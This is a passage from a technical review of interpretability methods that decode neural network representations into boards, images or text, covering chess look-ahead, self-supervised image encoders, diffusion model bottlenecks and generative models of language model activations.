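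In a more worrying example from medical imaging, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of brain scan into another (*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*). The networks removed tumours from the converted scans when the adversarial training used only healthy examples of the second type, and added tumours when it used only examples with tumours. Networks trained on pixel error alone were the least biased, but they also failed on tumours if they had never seen any.

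A decoder's confidence doesn't help detect such errors. When Koegler (2026) decoded random codes from the prior in *Game of Life autoencoder*, the boards had about 6.7 times the real density of living cells, but the decoder assigned its outputs a probability of 1.000.

A better check is to see what the decoder produces when there is nothing to decode. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, shuffled brain-scan data so that it held no information about the photographs people had viewed. An image generator still gave convincing reconstructions when the team generated five images each time and kept the best. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a ratio:

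strength of evidence = P(convincing output if the content is there) / P(convincing output if it isn't)

If a decoder produced a valid board from 95% of the hidden states that represent one and from 90% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, so a valid board would be almost no evidence that the hidden state represents one. One could estimate the second percentage by feeding shuffled hidden states to an adversarially trained decoder.

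### The attempt with chess

Wichers and colleagues wanted a way to detect planning. A network that chooses a chess move by evaluating possible future boards might represent those boards internally, and decoding them would show people what it predicts will happen. The paper mentions only that the idea didn't work on a larger chess network, and the forum post gives the details.

The team used an existing network modelled on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and left its weights unchanged. They trained a decoder to produce the current board from the first convolutional layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the network's outputs split. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between. The decoded boards often resembled the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. In one example, a rook disappeared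 and a queen appeared. The boards decoded from some layers showed legal queen moves, but not consistently, and adversarial training made no noticeable difference.

The Game of Life results suggest that this failure would be likely even in a network that plans. The chess network was trained without an autoencoder loss, and its layers don't share weights. In the Game of Life network, removing either feature alone had cut the score to 0.56 or 0.40. The team also suggests that a network may plan in terms of goals, such as attacking on one side of the board, without representing where every piece would stand. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network doesn't search or the method failed to detect its search.

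A month later, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reported look-ahead in a different chess network, Leela Chess Zero. The team searched for individual future moves instead of complete boards. Leela keeps a separate activation for each square, so they could replace one square's activation with its value from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the destination square of the player's move after next reduced the probability of the correct move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. A simple decoder could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy. The positions were difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, so they overstate how often Leela looks ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reported information about positions up to seven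 moves ahead, depending on the position.

In chess, a network's own output layers can decode its intermediate steps if one decodes moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's move-choosing output to every layer in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They found sensible move preferences throughout and stronger play in later layers. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. The team suspected that a learned preference for safe play was the cause, and steering the network against that preference recovered the right move in 71.7% of these cases.

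Failing to decode something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), steering could make most of the six language models tested perform a task about the colours of objects, even though the researchers could not decode information about the task from the activations with any decoder they tried.

### Later tests with known intermediate steps

The closest later experiments use calculations instead of boards. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly. They decoded its hidden states with the final output layer alone, and also by first passing them through the two blocks that normally come before that layer. The two methods often gave different results. On an arithmetic question, the same hidden state gave words such as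 "friendships" and "impulse" with the first method and digits with the second. Neither method showed the intermediate result clearly appearing before the final one.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) includes the kind of intervention that the Game of Life study lacks. Its small transformers also apply the same layers repeatedly and learned only from final answers. In one task, the network starts at an item and follows a list of links to others. One type of network kept the current item at a fixed position, where its own output layer could read it with 100% accuracy, even on lists longer than any in training. When the team swapped in the hidden state from another example, the network followed the next link from the new item, so it was using the item that the output layer decoded.

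In the other type of network, a hidden state could remain readable after it had stopped being useful. After several more passes, the output layer still identified an early item correctly 96.9% of the time, but the network's score for following the next link from that item had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single vector to the state raised the score to 0.698.

Some networks also gave correct final answers without representing all the steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave a model chains of arithmetic steps, each of which multiplies the running result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. They could decode the intermediate results in chains of two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two in longer chains.

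This is partly because such sums discard information. If the next multiplier is 10, running results of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model doesn't need to store which one it had. The Game of Life discards information too. A living cell far from any others dies at the next step without affecting other cells, so a network could omit it from an intermediate board and still predict the final board perfectly.

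## Images sampled from a self-supervised representation

Wichers and colleagues could score their decoder because each Game of Life state has one correct picture. Many images usually fit a photograph's representation, so the decoder has to fill in whatever the representation lacks. Comparing several samples from the same representation helps to identify what the decoder added, but some decoders can produce only one image per representation.

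### One picture per representation

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders to rebuild photographs from the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They minimised squared pixel error, which leads to blurry averages, as it does in a VAE, so only details that the representation determines come out sharp. A decoder could recover an image's colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's final class scores.

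But an average of many images generally doesn't have the same representation as any of them. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured the mismatch for a decoder trained on pixel error alone, using one of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Its pictures were off by 46% in pixels, but by 79% in representation when run back through AlexNet, where 100% is the average distance between two test images. Dosovitskiy and Brox then added a loss for matching the original image's features and an adversarial loss to make the pictures look natural. Pixel error rose to 55%, representation error fell to 48%, and the pictures became much sharper.

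This decoder also produces only one image per representation. Dosovitskiy and Brox considered feeding it random noise to get several, but the decoder could ignore the noise, because the loss does not reward variety and the training data has only one image for each representation.

### Modelling what the representation leaves out

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, get variety by giving the missing information a code of its own. They train a VAE on images, so that its code z̄ contains nearly everything in the picture, while the studied network's representation z contains only part of it. An invertible neural network, which can compute exactly in either direction, then learns the mapping

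v = t(z̄ | z)

where v is a code for whatever z leaves out. Training pushes v towards a standard Gaussian regardless of z, so v shouldn't repeat anything already in z. To draw a picture, they pick a random v, run t backwards to get z̄, and decode z̄ with the VAE. Repeating this with the same z and a new v gives a set of possible pictures. Rombach and colleagues interpret whatever stays constant across the set as information that the representation preserves, and whatever changes as information that the network has discarded.

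They used this on FaceNet, which recognises people by comparing representations of their faces. They drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several layers, and the variation grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, which is desirable in a network that identifies people from any angle, but glasses remained visible at every layer they examined. The pictures can't show anything that the VAE's code omits, and for faces that code has only 128 numbers.

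### A diffusion model as the decoder

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) train a single diffusion model to generate images directly from a representation. They mainly study self-supervised networks, which learn from photographs without labels. A typical method makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for both.

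Such a network has a backbone, here a ResNet-50, that computes 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector that converts them into the output used to compute the training loss. Users normally discard the projector after training, because the backbone's numbers work better for tasks such as classification. The loss rewards outputs that stay the same when an image is cropped or its colours are changed, so many people believed that the backbone's numbers stay the same too.

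Bordes and colleagues train the decoder on photographs, with the studied network's representation h of each one as the condition. The studied network stays frozen. (The diffusion model has internal representations of its own, but here it serves only as a decoder.) A fully connected layer reduces h to 512 numbers, which enter every block of the diffusion model through conditional batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each channel u of a layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In the conditional version, the scale γ and the shift β depend on h:

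output = γ(h) × (u − mean) / standard deviation + β(h)

The representation can therefore strengthen or suppress each channel at every denoising step, by the same amount across the whole image.

Sampling starts from random noise, and different noise produces different pictures for the same h. Dosovitskiy and Brox had pointed out that each h has only one training image, so the variety presumably arises because the decoder treats similar representations alike instead of memorising every h separately. When the image is mostly noise, many pictures are plausible, and the early denoising steps narrow these to one. How much the samples vary then depends partly on how finely the decoder distinguishes an h from its neighbours.

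To check that the samples match h, the team ran them back through the network being studied. For each sample, they ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by how close their representations were to the sample's. A rank of 1 means that the photograph h came from was the closest.

| How the studied network was trained | Mean rank of the original photograph |
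| --- | --- |
| Dino (self-supervised) | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 1.00 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 1.01 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 1.16 |
| With labels (supervised) | 5.65 |

Bordes and colleagues suggest that the supervised network does worse because its training gives all images of a class similar representations, so even a small error can leave another photograph closer to h than the sample is. Conversely, where representations are far apart, a sample can be some distance from h and still rank first. But in the examples where they show distances, the samples were closer to the original than its nearest neighbour in the whole ImageNet training set.

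### What the backbone and the projector keep

When the team sampled images from the backbone's output, the animal kept its pose and size. Images sampled from the projector's output, using separately trained decoders, varied far more and kept only the general subject. This fits with linear classifiers being about 10 percentage points less accurate on the projector's output than on the backbone's.

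The team then altered the original photograph to see whether the samples would change too. When they zoomed in or out, or removed or changed the colour, samples from the backbone changed to match. Shifting the photograph vertically made no visible difference. So the backbone keeps much of the information that training was supposed to remove, probably because the loss applies only to the projector's output, and the projector can remove that information itself.

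Projectors differ in what information they keep, though. Samples from Dino's projector no longer reflected background colour or whether the photograph was greyscale, but did reflect the object's size. SimCLR's projector kept some information about the background. The Barlow Twins projector outputs 8,192 numbers, four times as many as the backbone, and its samples differed from the backbone's mainly in being less sensitive to colour.

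Samples from the supervised network varied more in background and style than those from self-supervised backbones, as one might expect of a network trained only to classify objects. In an adversarial attack, the team altered a photograph of a dog slightly so that a classifier would label it a lion. Samples from the supervised network then showed lions, while samples from the self-supervised ones showed dogs until the alteration was large enough to see.

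All these comparisons rely on looking at a small number of examples. For the altered photographs, the main comparison shows three samples per condition.

Bordes and colleagues also used the method to diagnose a failure. They trained a self-supervised network with cropping as the only augmentation. A linear classifier on its representations reached 95% accuracy on the training images but only about 20% on validation images. Samples from this network matched the original image's colours but not its shapes. For a guitar, they showed other things in similar colours. The network had apparently learned to match crops of the same photograph by colour, which is usually similar between them. A normally trained network went through a similar phase. After one pass through the training data, samples from the representation of a parrot showed vehicles in the parrot's colours. After five passes, shapes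 were better defined.

### A network with random weights

As a control, Bordes and colleagues trained a decoder for a ResNet-50 with random weights. They show its samples for a satellite photograph of the Earth next to samples from a supervised network and from Dino, but they don't describe the random network's samples or report its mean rank.

The control is important because a network with random weights can still preserve a good deal of information about an image, such as its overall colours. Each of the 2,048 numbers is still a fixed function of the pixels. In one experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox used an AlexNet with random weights to compute the feature loss, and the resulting decoder still preserved the key features of the images. A detail in a trained network's samples is therefore not evidence of training if a random network's samples share it, and the same applies to the clusters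 on Rauber and colleagues' maps.

This doesn't weaken the finding that training did not remove certain information from the backbone. It matters more for claims that a network has learned to represent something. A single photograph is too little to support such claims. A fuller control would repeat the greyscale and zoom tests on the random network with many photographs.

### What shared and varying details can prove

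A perfect decoder would draw from the distribution

p(x | h) ∝ p(x) if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise

where f is the studied network and p(x) is how common the image x is in the decoder's training data. A detail can therefore be the same in every sample for two reasons. Either h determines it, or nearly all the training images that fit h happen to have it.

Suppose h records only that the photograph shows a husky, and 90% of the huskies in the training data are in snow. The chance that seven samples all show snow is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, even though h contains nothing about the background. In a real example, Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2015 decoders rebuilt colour images from simple features computed on greyscale copies, which can't contain colour. The decoders often got the colours of sky, sea, grass and trees right, and sometimes gave other things the wrong colour.

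Altering the original photograph is a better test of what h encodes than counting shared details. If the samples turn grey when the photograph does, h must carry information about colour, because h is the only input to the generator that changed. The husky's snow would fail this test, because the samples would still show snow if the husky were moved to a beach.

Variation seems to be stronger evidence. If two pictures have exactly the same h but different backgrounds, then h can't determine the background. In practice, the samples' representations only come close to h, and the small remaining difference could encode the background. The decoder may also fail to use a detail that is in h, because it has too little capacity or wasn't trained on similar images.

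Bordes and colleagues found that their ImageNet decoder did badly on the colour-coded maps from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Each colour in these maps marks a type of object. They then trained a new decoder on such maps without changing the Dino network, which had been trained only on ImageNet. The new decoder rebuilt the maps almost exactly, so the representation already contained the information needed to do so.

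A later experiment shows how much a decoder can lose even on ordinary photographs. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) added layers to a pretrained text-to-image diffusion model and fed them an image classifier's last feature map, which in ResNet-50 is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell. They also tried feeding in the average over the grid. They then ran the generated pictures through the classifier and counted how often its top class for the original photograph was among its top five for the picture. As a baseline, they generated pictures from class names and counted how often the named class was in the top five.

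| Classifier | Pictures from the full grid | Pictures from the average | Pictures from the class name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 87% | 47% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 95% | 47% | 93% |

These classifiers compute their output from the average, so the average must contain everything that determines the class. Yet most images sampled from it failed the test. If we assumed that details that vary between samples are absent from the representation, we would wrongly conclude that it lacks the information that determines the class.

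The last column shows that the test is also fairly easy to pass, because a picture made from the class name alone does about as well as one made from the full grid. Neukirch and colleagues also compared the feature maps directly, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Pictures from the full grid scored between 0.40 and 0.61, and those from the average scored between 0.09 and 0.18.

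### Decoding the predictions of I-JEPA

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduces I-JEPA and uses the diffusion decoder to examine its predictions. I-JEPA is given part of a photograph and learns to predict the representations of the hidden parts. It never predicts pixels, so viewing its predictions requires training a decoder. The team froze I-JEPA, averaged the predicted representations over each hidden region, and trained a diffusion model to generate images from the averages.

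The samples showed plausible object parts in the correct pose, such as the back of a bird or the top of a car, but fine detail and backgrounds varied. The team concluded that the predictor discards those details. They stated Rombach and colleagues' rule about constant and changing details without qualification. *Missing Target-Relevant Information Prediction with World Model*, a 2025 paper on image search, repeats the rule in almost the same words.

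The averaging makes the conclusion less certain. I-JEPA has a separate representation for each small patch of the image. Fine detail could be present in these representations but lost in the average, or the decoder could fail to extract it. A decoder that received each patch's representation separately would help to settle this.

The team also compared I-JEPA's encoder with MSN, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for altered and partly hidden copies of an image. Samples from MSN varied more in the pose, size and number of objects. The two networks also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Tests with labels support the claim that I-JEPA keeps spatial information, though. On a task about the distance of objects, a linear classifier scored 72.4% with I-JEPA's representations and 53.4% with those of a Dino network. The team didn't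 report this test for MSN.

### Decoders for newer encoders

Some recent work has returned to decoders that produce one image per representation. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained such decoders on 115,000 photographs to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders used in systems that combine images and text. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested. The two encoders have the same architecture, but SigLIP2 was trained on multilingual data and SigLIP on English, so the extra tasks may not explain the whole difference.

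The team also looked for a simple rule connecting features to colour. They swapped the red and blue channels in a set of photographs and found the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) that best converted the original features into those of the swapped versions. When they applied Q to a photograph's features and decoded the result, they got the picture with red and blue exchanged. This is stronger evidence about how the features represent colour than a good reconstruction, because Q predicts how a particular change in the features will change the picture.

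A viewer can't tell from a single image whether the decoder has guessed. In *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) show an existing decoder for deep features turning a grey Christmas hat red. The red hat looks natural, and a viewer can spot the mistake only by comparing it with the original. If several samples had hats of different colours, the viewer would at least know not to trust the colour.

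Their own system, RevFlow, works backwards through DINOv3, a recent self-supervised encoder. One stage generates deep-layer features, the next generates shallower-layer features that fit them, and a small decoder turns these into pixels. Reconstructions from the shallower layer reached 30.25 decibels on a standard measure of pixel accuracy, compared with 18.09 for the decoder that changed the hat. That is about 16 times less squared error, even though the new decoder has 89 million parameters and the other has 415 million. The extra accuracy comes largely from starting at a layer that still contains the detail, so it doesn't show how much detail the deep features hold.

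Shi and colleagues built RevFlow to generate images, but its second stage could also help inspect the encoder. Running it repeatedly from the same deep features would show which colours and textures those features do not determine.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A representation may contain details that the network doesn't use. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this in 2015 by setting AlexNet's five highest class scores to zero. A decoder could still rebuild the image well from the remaining scores. Most of the information about the picture was in the small differences between the scores of classes that AlexNet had rejected. Someone who reads only the top answer doesn't use these differences.

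Dino's backbone contains information about whether a photograph is greyscale, but the projector, the next part of the network, largely discards it. A classifier trained on the backbone could still use that information. A decoder trained separately can't show whether a detail is used, because that depends on what comes after the representation.

To test directly which facial attributes FaceNet uses, Rombach and colleagues changed one at a time, such as hair colour, beard or glasses, and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. FaceNet identifies people by the distances between its outputs, so a large movement can change its decision. Gender and glasses had particularly large effects, so in this case the samples had pointed to a detail that affects the result. The effect of glasses suggests that FaceNet may fail to recognise people after they put them on.

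One can also change the representation itself. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one component of a feature map to a quarter of its strength, then decoded the original and modified maps from the same random noise. For an image of an indigo bunting, the differences showed that one component corresponded to the sky, another to the bird's head and breast, and a third to branches and leaves. The team warns that a modified map may be unlike any the decoder was trained on. To test whether the classifier relies on the branches, one can feed the modified map directly into the classifier's remaining layers, without using the decoder.

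## The bottleneck layer inside an image diffusion model

The network being studied can itself be a diffusion model. In many image diffusion models, activations pass through a narrow middle layer. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that adding a vector to the activations at this layer can make a face smile or turn a church into a temple without changing the model's weights.

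### The U-Net and its middle layer

The network that estimates the noise at each denoising step is often a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image in stages while adding channels, and its second half enlarges the result. In Kwon and colleagues' models, an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours (196,608 numbers) shrinks to an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers in each cell (32,768 numbers). They call this activation h, and the space of its possible values h-space.

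A U-Net also has skip connections, which pass the output of each early stage directly to the matching late stage. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, they carry fine detail to the second half of the network without sending it through the bottleneck.

A VAE computes one code per image, but a diffusion model computes a new h at every step. Over 1,000 steps, that is about 33 million numbers, or 167 times as many as in the picture. The early values come from almost pure noise and the late ones from a nearly finished picture, so the same number may mean different things at different steps. The network doesn't carry h over between steps, so changing it at one step affects later steps only through the noisy image. The second half of the U-Net can't decode h alone because it also needs the skip connections. Kwon and colleagues therefore studied h by changing it during generation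 and looking at the finished pictures.

### Applying a shift to half of each step

If x is the noisy image and e is the network's noise estimate, a denoising step first estimates the clean image:

P = (x − √(1 − a²)·e) / a

where a is the weight of the clean image in the noisy one. It then mixes some of the estimated noise back in:

next x = a′·P + √(1 − a′²)·e

where a′ is slightly larger than a. This version of the process, called DDIM, adds no fresh random noise. Running it backwards gives a starting point that reproduces a real photograph almost exactly, so the method can edit real photographs as well as generated ones.

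A shift in h changes e, which affects the two terms in opposite directions. Suppose a² is 0.4995, a′² is 0.5, and the shift raises one number in e by 1. The first term falls by 0.7078 and the second rises by 0.7071, so the next image changes by only 0.0007. To avoid this cancellation, Kwon and colleagues apply the shift Δh only when estimating the clean image:

next x = a′·P(h + Δh) + √(1 − a′²)·e(h)

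The full change of 0.7078 then remains, which is about 1,000 times as large. This requires running the network twice per step, once with the shift and once without.

A symmetric shift can still change the picture despite the cancellation. The same tiny factor multiplies all of e, yet e still turns noise into a picture over many steps. A shift that pushes the same way at every step can add up too. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found that symmetric shifts work. The asymmetric method amplifies the effect, but rescaling a symmetric shift gives very similar pictures.

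### Learning a shift from two phrases

To learn a shift, Kwon and colleagues use CLIP, a separate model that represents images and texts as vectors in a shared space. For a smile, they give it the phrases "face" and "smiling face" and take the difference between the two text vectors, ΔT. They also take the difference ΔI between CLIP's vectors for the edited and original estimates of the clean image. Training minimises

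loss = w₁ × (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + w₂ × |edited P − original P|

where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. The first term is smallest when the image changes in the same direction as the text, and the second discourages unrelated changes.

Optimising a separate Δh for each step was slow and sensitive to the learning rate, so the team trained a small two-layer network that outputs Δh from h and the step number. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards, using 1,000 images.

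They apply the shift only in the earlier part of generation, when the main content takes shape. The steps count down from 1,000, and the shift for a smile stops at step 513. A self-portrait in the style of Frida Kahlo requires a bigger change, so its shift continues until step 321. From step 167 onwards, adding a little random noise improves the fine detail.

### How well shifts carry over

A shift that the team optimised to make the person in one photograph smile also made people in other photographs smile. Averaging the shifts for 20 images gave almost the same results as using each image's own shift. When the team shifted e directly instead of h, a change that worked on one photograph distorted others.

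The effects were also roughly linear. Doubling a shift strengthened the smile and halving it weakened the smile. A negative multiple reduced the smile, although training had never used negative multiples. Adding the shifts for "young" and "sad" produced a face that was both.

Kwon and colleagues also averaged a shift over all the editing steps and added that average at each step, which changed the results only slightly, in details such as hair. The learned shifts seem less consistent late in generation, when they move further from their average. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), a study of artistic style, reports that the h values of pictures by different artists stay in separate clusters at four noise levels.

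Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the image. Shifts in the layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and shifts in later layers caused severe artefacts.

Most of this evidence consists of example pictures, but the team also had 80 people compare the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each attribute. Overall, participants preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for changes that took faces outside the training data, such as turning them into Neanderthals. These figures measure the quality of the edits, not linearity. *RemEdit* (2026) argues that a curved geometry explains the stability of h-space better than linearity does. Small shifts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a curved surface is almost flat over short distances.

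The shifts transferred less well between images in a model trained on ImageNet's varied photographs. One orange, several oranges and a cut orange had different representations in that model, so the team had to learn each shift from a set of similar images. They also note that their shifts seldom change the overall style or the objects around the main subject.

### Directions found without labels

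CLIP training finds a shift that produces a requested change, but that shift may not be a prominent direction in the model's own activations. Haas and colleagues looked for prominent directions with PCA. They generated random faces, recorded h at every step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. They then joined the first components from all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Finally, they added these directions to new samples to see what changed.

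Several directions controlled pose, gender, age and smiling. Moving the same distance in a random direction made only minor changes, and moving further degraded the picture. But people had to work out what each direction meant by looking at the results, and the faces were all aligned in the same way. In models that generate churches and bedrooms, the directions were harder to interpret.

PCA also missed small local changes, such as closing the eyes. To find those, the team took a single image and calculated which directions in h would change e the most. This produced directions for closing the eyes and raising the eyebrows, and these directions had similar effects on other faces.

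A direction can change much more than its name suggests. In another experiment, Haas and colleagues used labels, taking the average difference in h between faces with an attribute and faces without it. They then measured the effects with CLIP. The direction for glasses changed the glasses score by 0.32, but the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66. To separate one direction v₁ from another, v₂, they subtracted the overlap:

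new v₁ = v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / v₂·v₂) v₂

After they did this for all the other attributes, the effect of the glasses direction on age fell to 0.13 and on gender to 0.07. But its effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, almost as large as its effect on glasses (0.38).

### What goes around the bottleneck

Haas and colleagues also swapped the full sequence of h values between two generated faces, leaving the starting noise and all later random noise unchanged. Features such as gender switched between the faces, but each face's background stayed the same. The researchers concluded that h is "not a complete latent representation", since it doesn't fully determine the image.

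Unlike the controller in *World Models*, the second half of a U-Net gets information through skip connections as well as from a narrow code. *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025) counts 12 skip connections in the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and uses them to transfer both style and content between images. *FreeU* (2023) found that skip connections carry mainly high-frequency information, meaning fine detail such as edges and texture. A detail missing from h may therefore still reach the second half through a skip connection.

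*Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026) measures the effect of these skip connections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. Adding the connections improved the FID from 3.50 to 3.10 in a transformer with a narrow middle, but made almost no difference in one with the same width throughout (3.59 without them and 3.63 with them).

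### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators have no narrow layer to inspect. *Positional Encoding Field* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 3, Flux.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image among the models that use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A diffusion transformer divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. *Sprint* (2025) points out that in the standard design, every layer processes the full set of tokens.

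Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, describe a different kind of bottleneck in the vectors that specify what the model should draw. The vectors for different ImageNet classes were over 99% similar in direction, and removing up to two-thirds of their dimensions left image quality largely unaffected. Because these vectors represent only what to draw, they can't show how a particular picture is developing.

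### Asking a transformer's activations questions

Researchers can add their own bottleneck to models like these. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adapting a method first used on language models. At each layer, the diffusion model has 1,024 image tokens of 1,536 numbers each, which together contain twice as many numbers as the finished picture. A small convolutional network condenses them into 64 vectors, which take the place of 64 words in the language model's input and are followed by the question in ordinary English.

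The team generated images from 500,000 prompts and used another AI model to write about 2.5 million questions and answers about them. Some questions were about things stated in the prompt, and others were about details the diffusion model had to fill in, such as the colour of the letter for the prompt "capital letter a". The team trained the convolutional network and the language model together on these examples, with a separate reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

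At step 6, the decoded picture is often still too blurred to show the details. The team tested the reader on 1,000 new images, with these results:

| What the model received with the question | Correct on prompt content | Correct on other details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 12% | 36% |
| Activations from another image | 22% | 38% |
| The picture decoded at step 6 | 24% | 44% |
| The right activations | 55% | 67% |

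A vision-language model answered from the decoded picture, and the reader gave the other answers. The comparison favours the reader because it had trained on millions of these questions, while the vision-language model had no special training on unfinished pictures. The results with another image's activations are a better baseline and show that the reader used information about the particular image. An AI model judged all the answers. A second model, which had written the training answers, agreed with the first on over 90% of the reader's answers, but the team didn't check either model against human judgement.

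Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while accuracy on colours, clothing and textures improved most by step 21. Yamamoto and colleagues caution that low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent. Each reader did worse at steps far from the one it was trained on, so even though fixed shifts worked across many steps in Kwon and colleagues' models, that doesn't mean one reader will work across all steps.

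High accuracy is also ambiguous, because a large language model might have learned to predict some details that the diffusion model hasn't yet computed. If the process adds no fresh noise, the noisy image and the prompt at step 6 already determine the final picture, so a powerful decoder could predict details of it, much as it could compute a later Game of Life board from an earlier one.

Two further experiments tested whether the reader had found something that the diffusion model uses. In the first, the team trained small additions to the diffusion model's weights so that the reader would give a chosen answer, such as that the image was a pencil sketch. They compared this method with alternatives under the same limits on how much the picture could change. Under the strictest limit, it produced the intended attribute in 41% of images, compared with 17% for an existing method, Concept Sliders,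 and 16% when the vision-language model replaced the reader. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 81%, 76% and 31%.

The second experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red or a blue door. The team used the gradients of the reader's answers to estimate how much each of 1,375 components of the diffusion model contributed to the difference. They then regenerated one image of each pair, replacing the outputs of the top-ranked components with those from the other image. Replacing four components changed the attribute in 45 of 80 images, and replacing 32 changed it in 69. Replacing 32 random components changed it in 10.

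Some of the top components, particularly in the first block of layers, scored highly for every attribute, so they may matter for image generation in general. To check this, the team repeated the first experiment but changed only eight components. Success averaged 34% when the components were chosen for the attribute, 17% when they were chosen for a different attribute, and 8% when they were chosen at random.

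## A diffusion model of a language model's activations

Yamamoto and colleagues used a language model to inspect a diffusion model. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, training a diffusion model on a language model's activations. Their model, called a Generative Latent Prior (GLP), generates new activations rather than turning existing ones into pictures or sentences. In doing so, it learns which activations are normal for the language model.

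The researchers studied two open Llama language models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They ran web pages through each model and recorded the residual stream at a middle layer, which gives one vector per token. Each vector has 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger. The training set had a billion vectors. Storing the larger model's vectors would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per number, so the researchers produced them during training and discarded them after use.

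PCA assumes that a few straight axes describe the activations well, and an SAE assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions. The GLP makes neither assumption. It also has no low-dimensional latent space to draw as a map.

### Removing noise from an activation

Luo and colleagues rescale every number in the activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then mix each activation z₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

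z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the activation is clean, and at t = 1 only noise remains. This version of diffusion, called flow matching, moves from data to noise in a straight line at a constant velocity:

u = ε − z₀

A network learns to predict u from z_t and t by minimising the squared error. To generate an activation, it starts from random noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in small steps:

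z_t′ = z_t + û·(t′ − t)

where û is the predicted velocity and t′ is slightly smaller than t.

Suppose one number in the activation is 2 and its noise is −1. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the true velocity is −3. Moving to t = 0 at that velocity gives 0.5 + (−3)(−0.5) = 2, the original number. But many activations could have produced the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average velocity over all the activations that fit. From pure noise, every activation fits equally well, so a single step to t = 0 would land on the mean activation. Taking many small steps narrows the possibilities gradually, which produces varied samples.

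The network is a stack of 3 to 24 feedforward blocks. It has no attention layers because it processes each token's activation separately. For the smaller language model, each block takes in 4,096 numbers and expands them to 8,192, both more than an activation contains. Luo and colleagues found this extra width critical for generating good samples. The largest GLP for that model has 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the language model, although it models activations from only one layer.

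### Noise as a bottleneck

To reconstruct an activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with noise at t = 0.5 and then use the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. Without the noise, the GLP could copy the activation. They compare the noise to the sparse code of an SAE, because the GLP has to fill in the missing details from what it has learned about activations in general.

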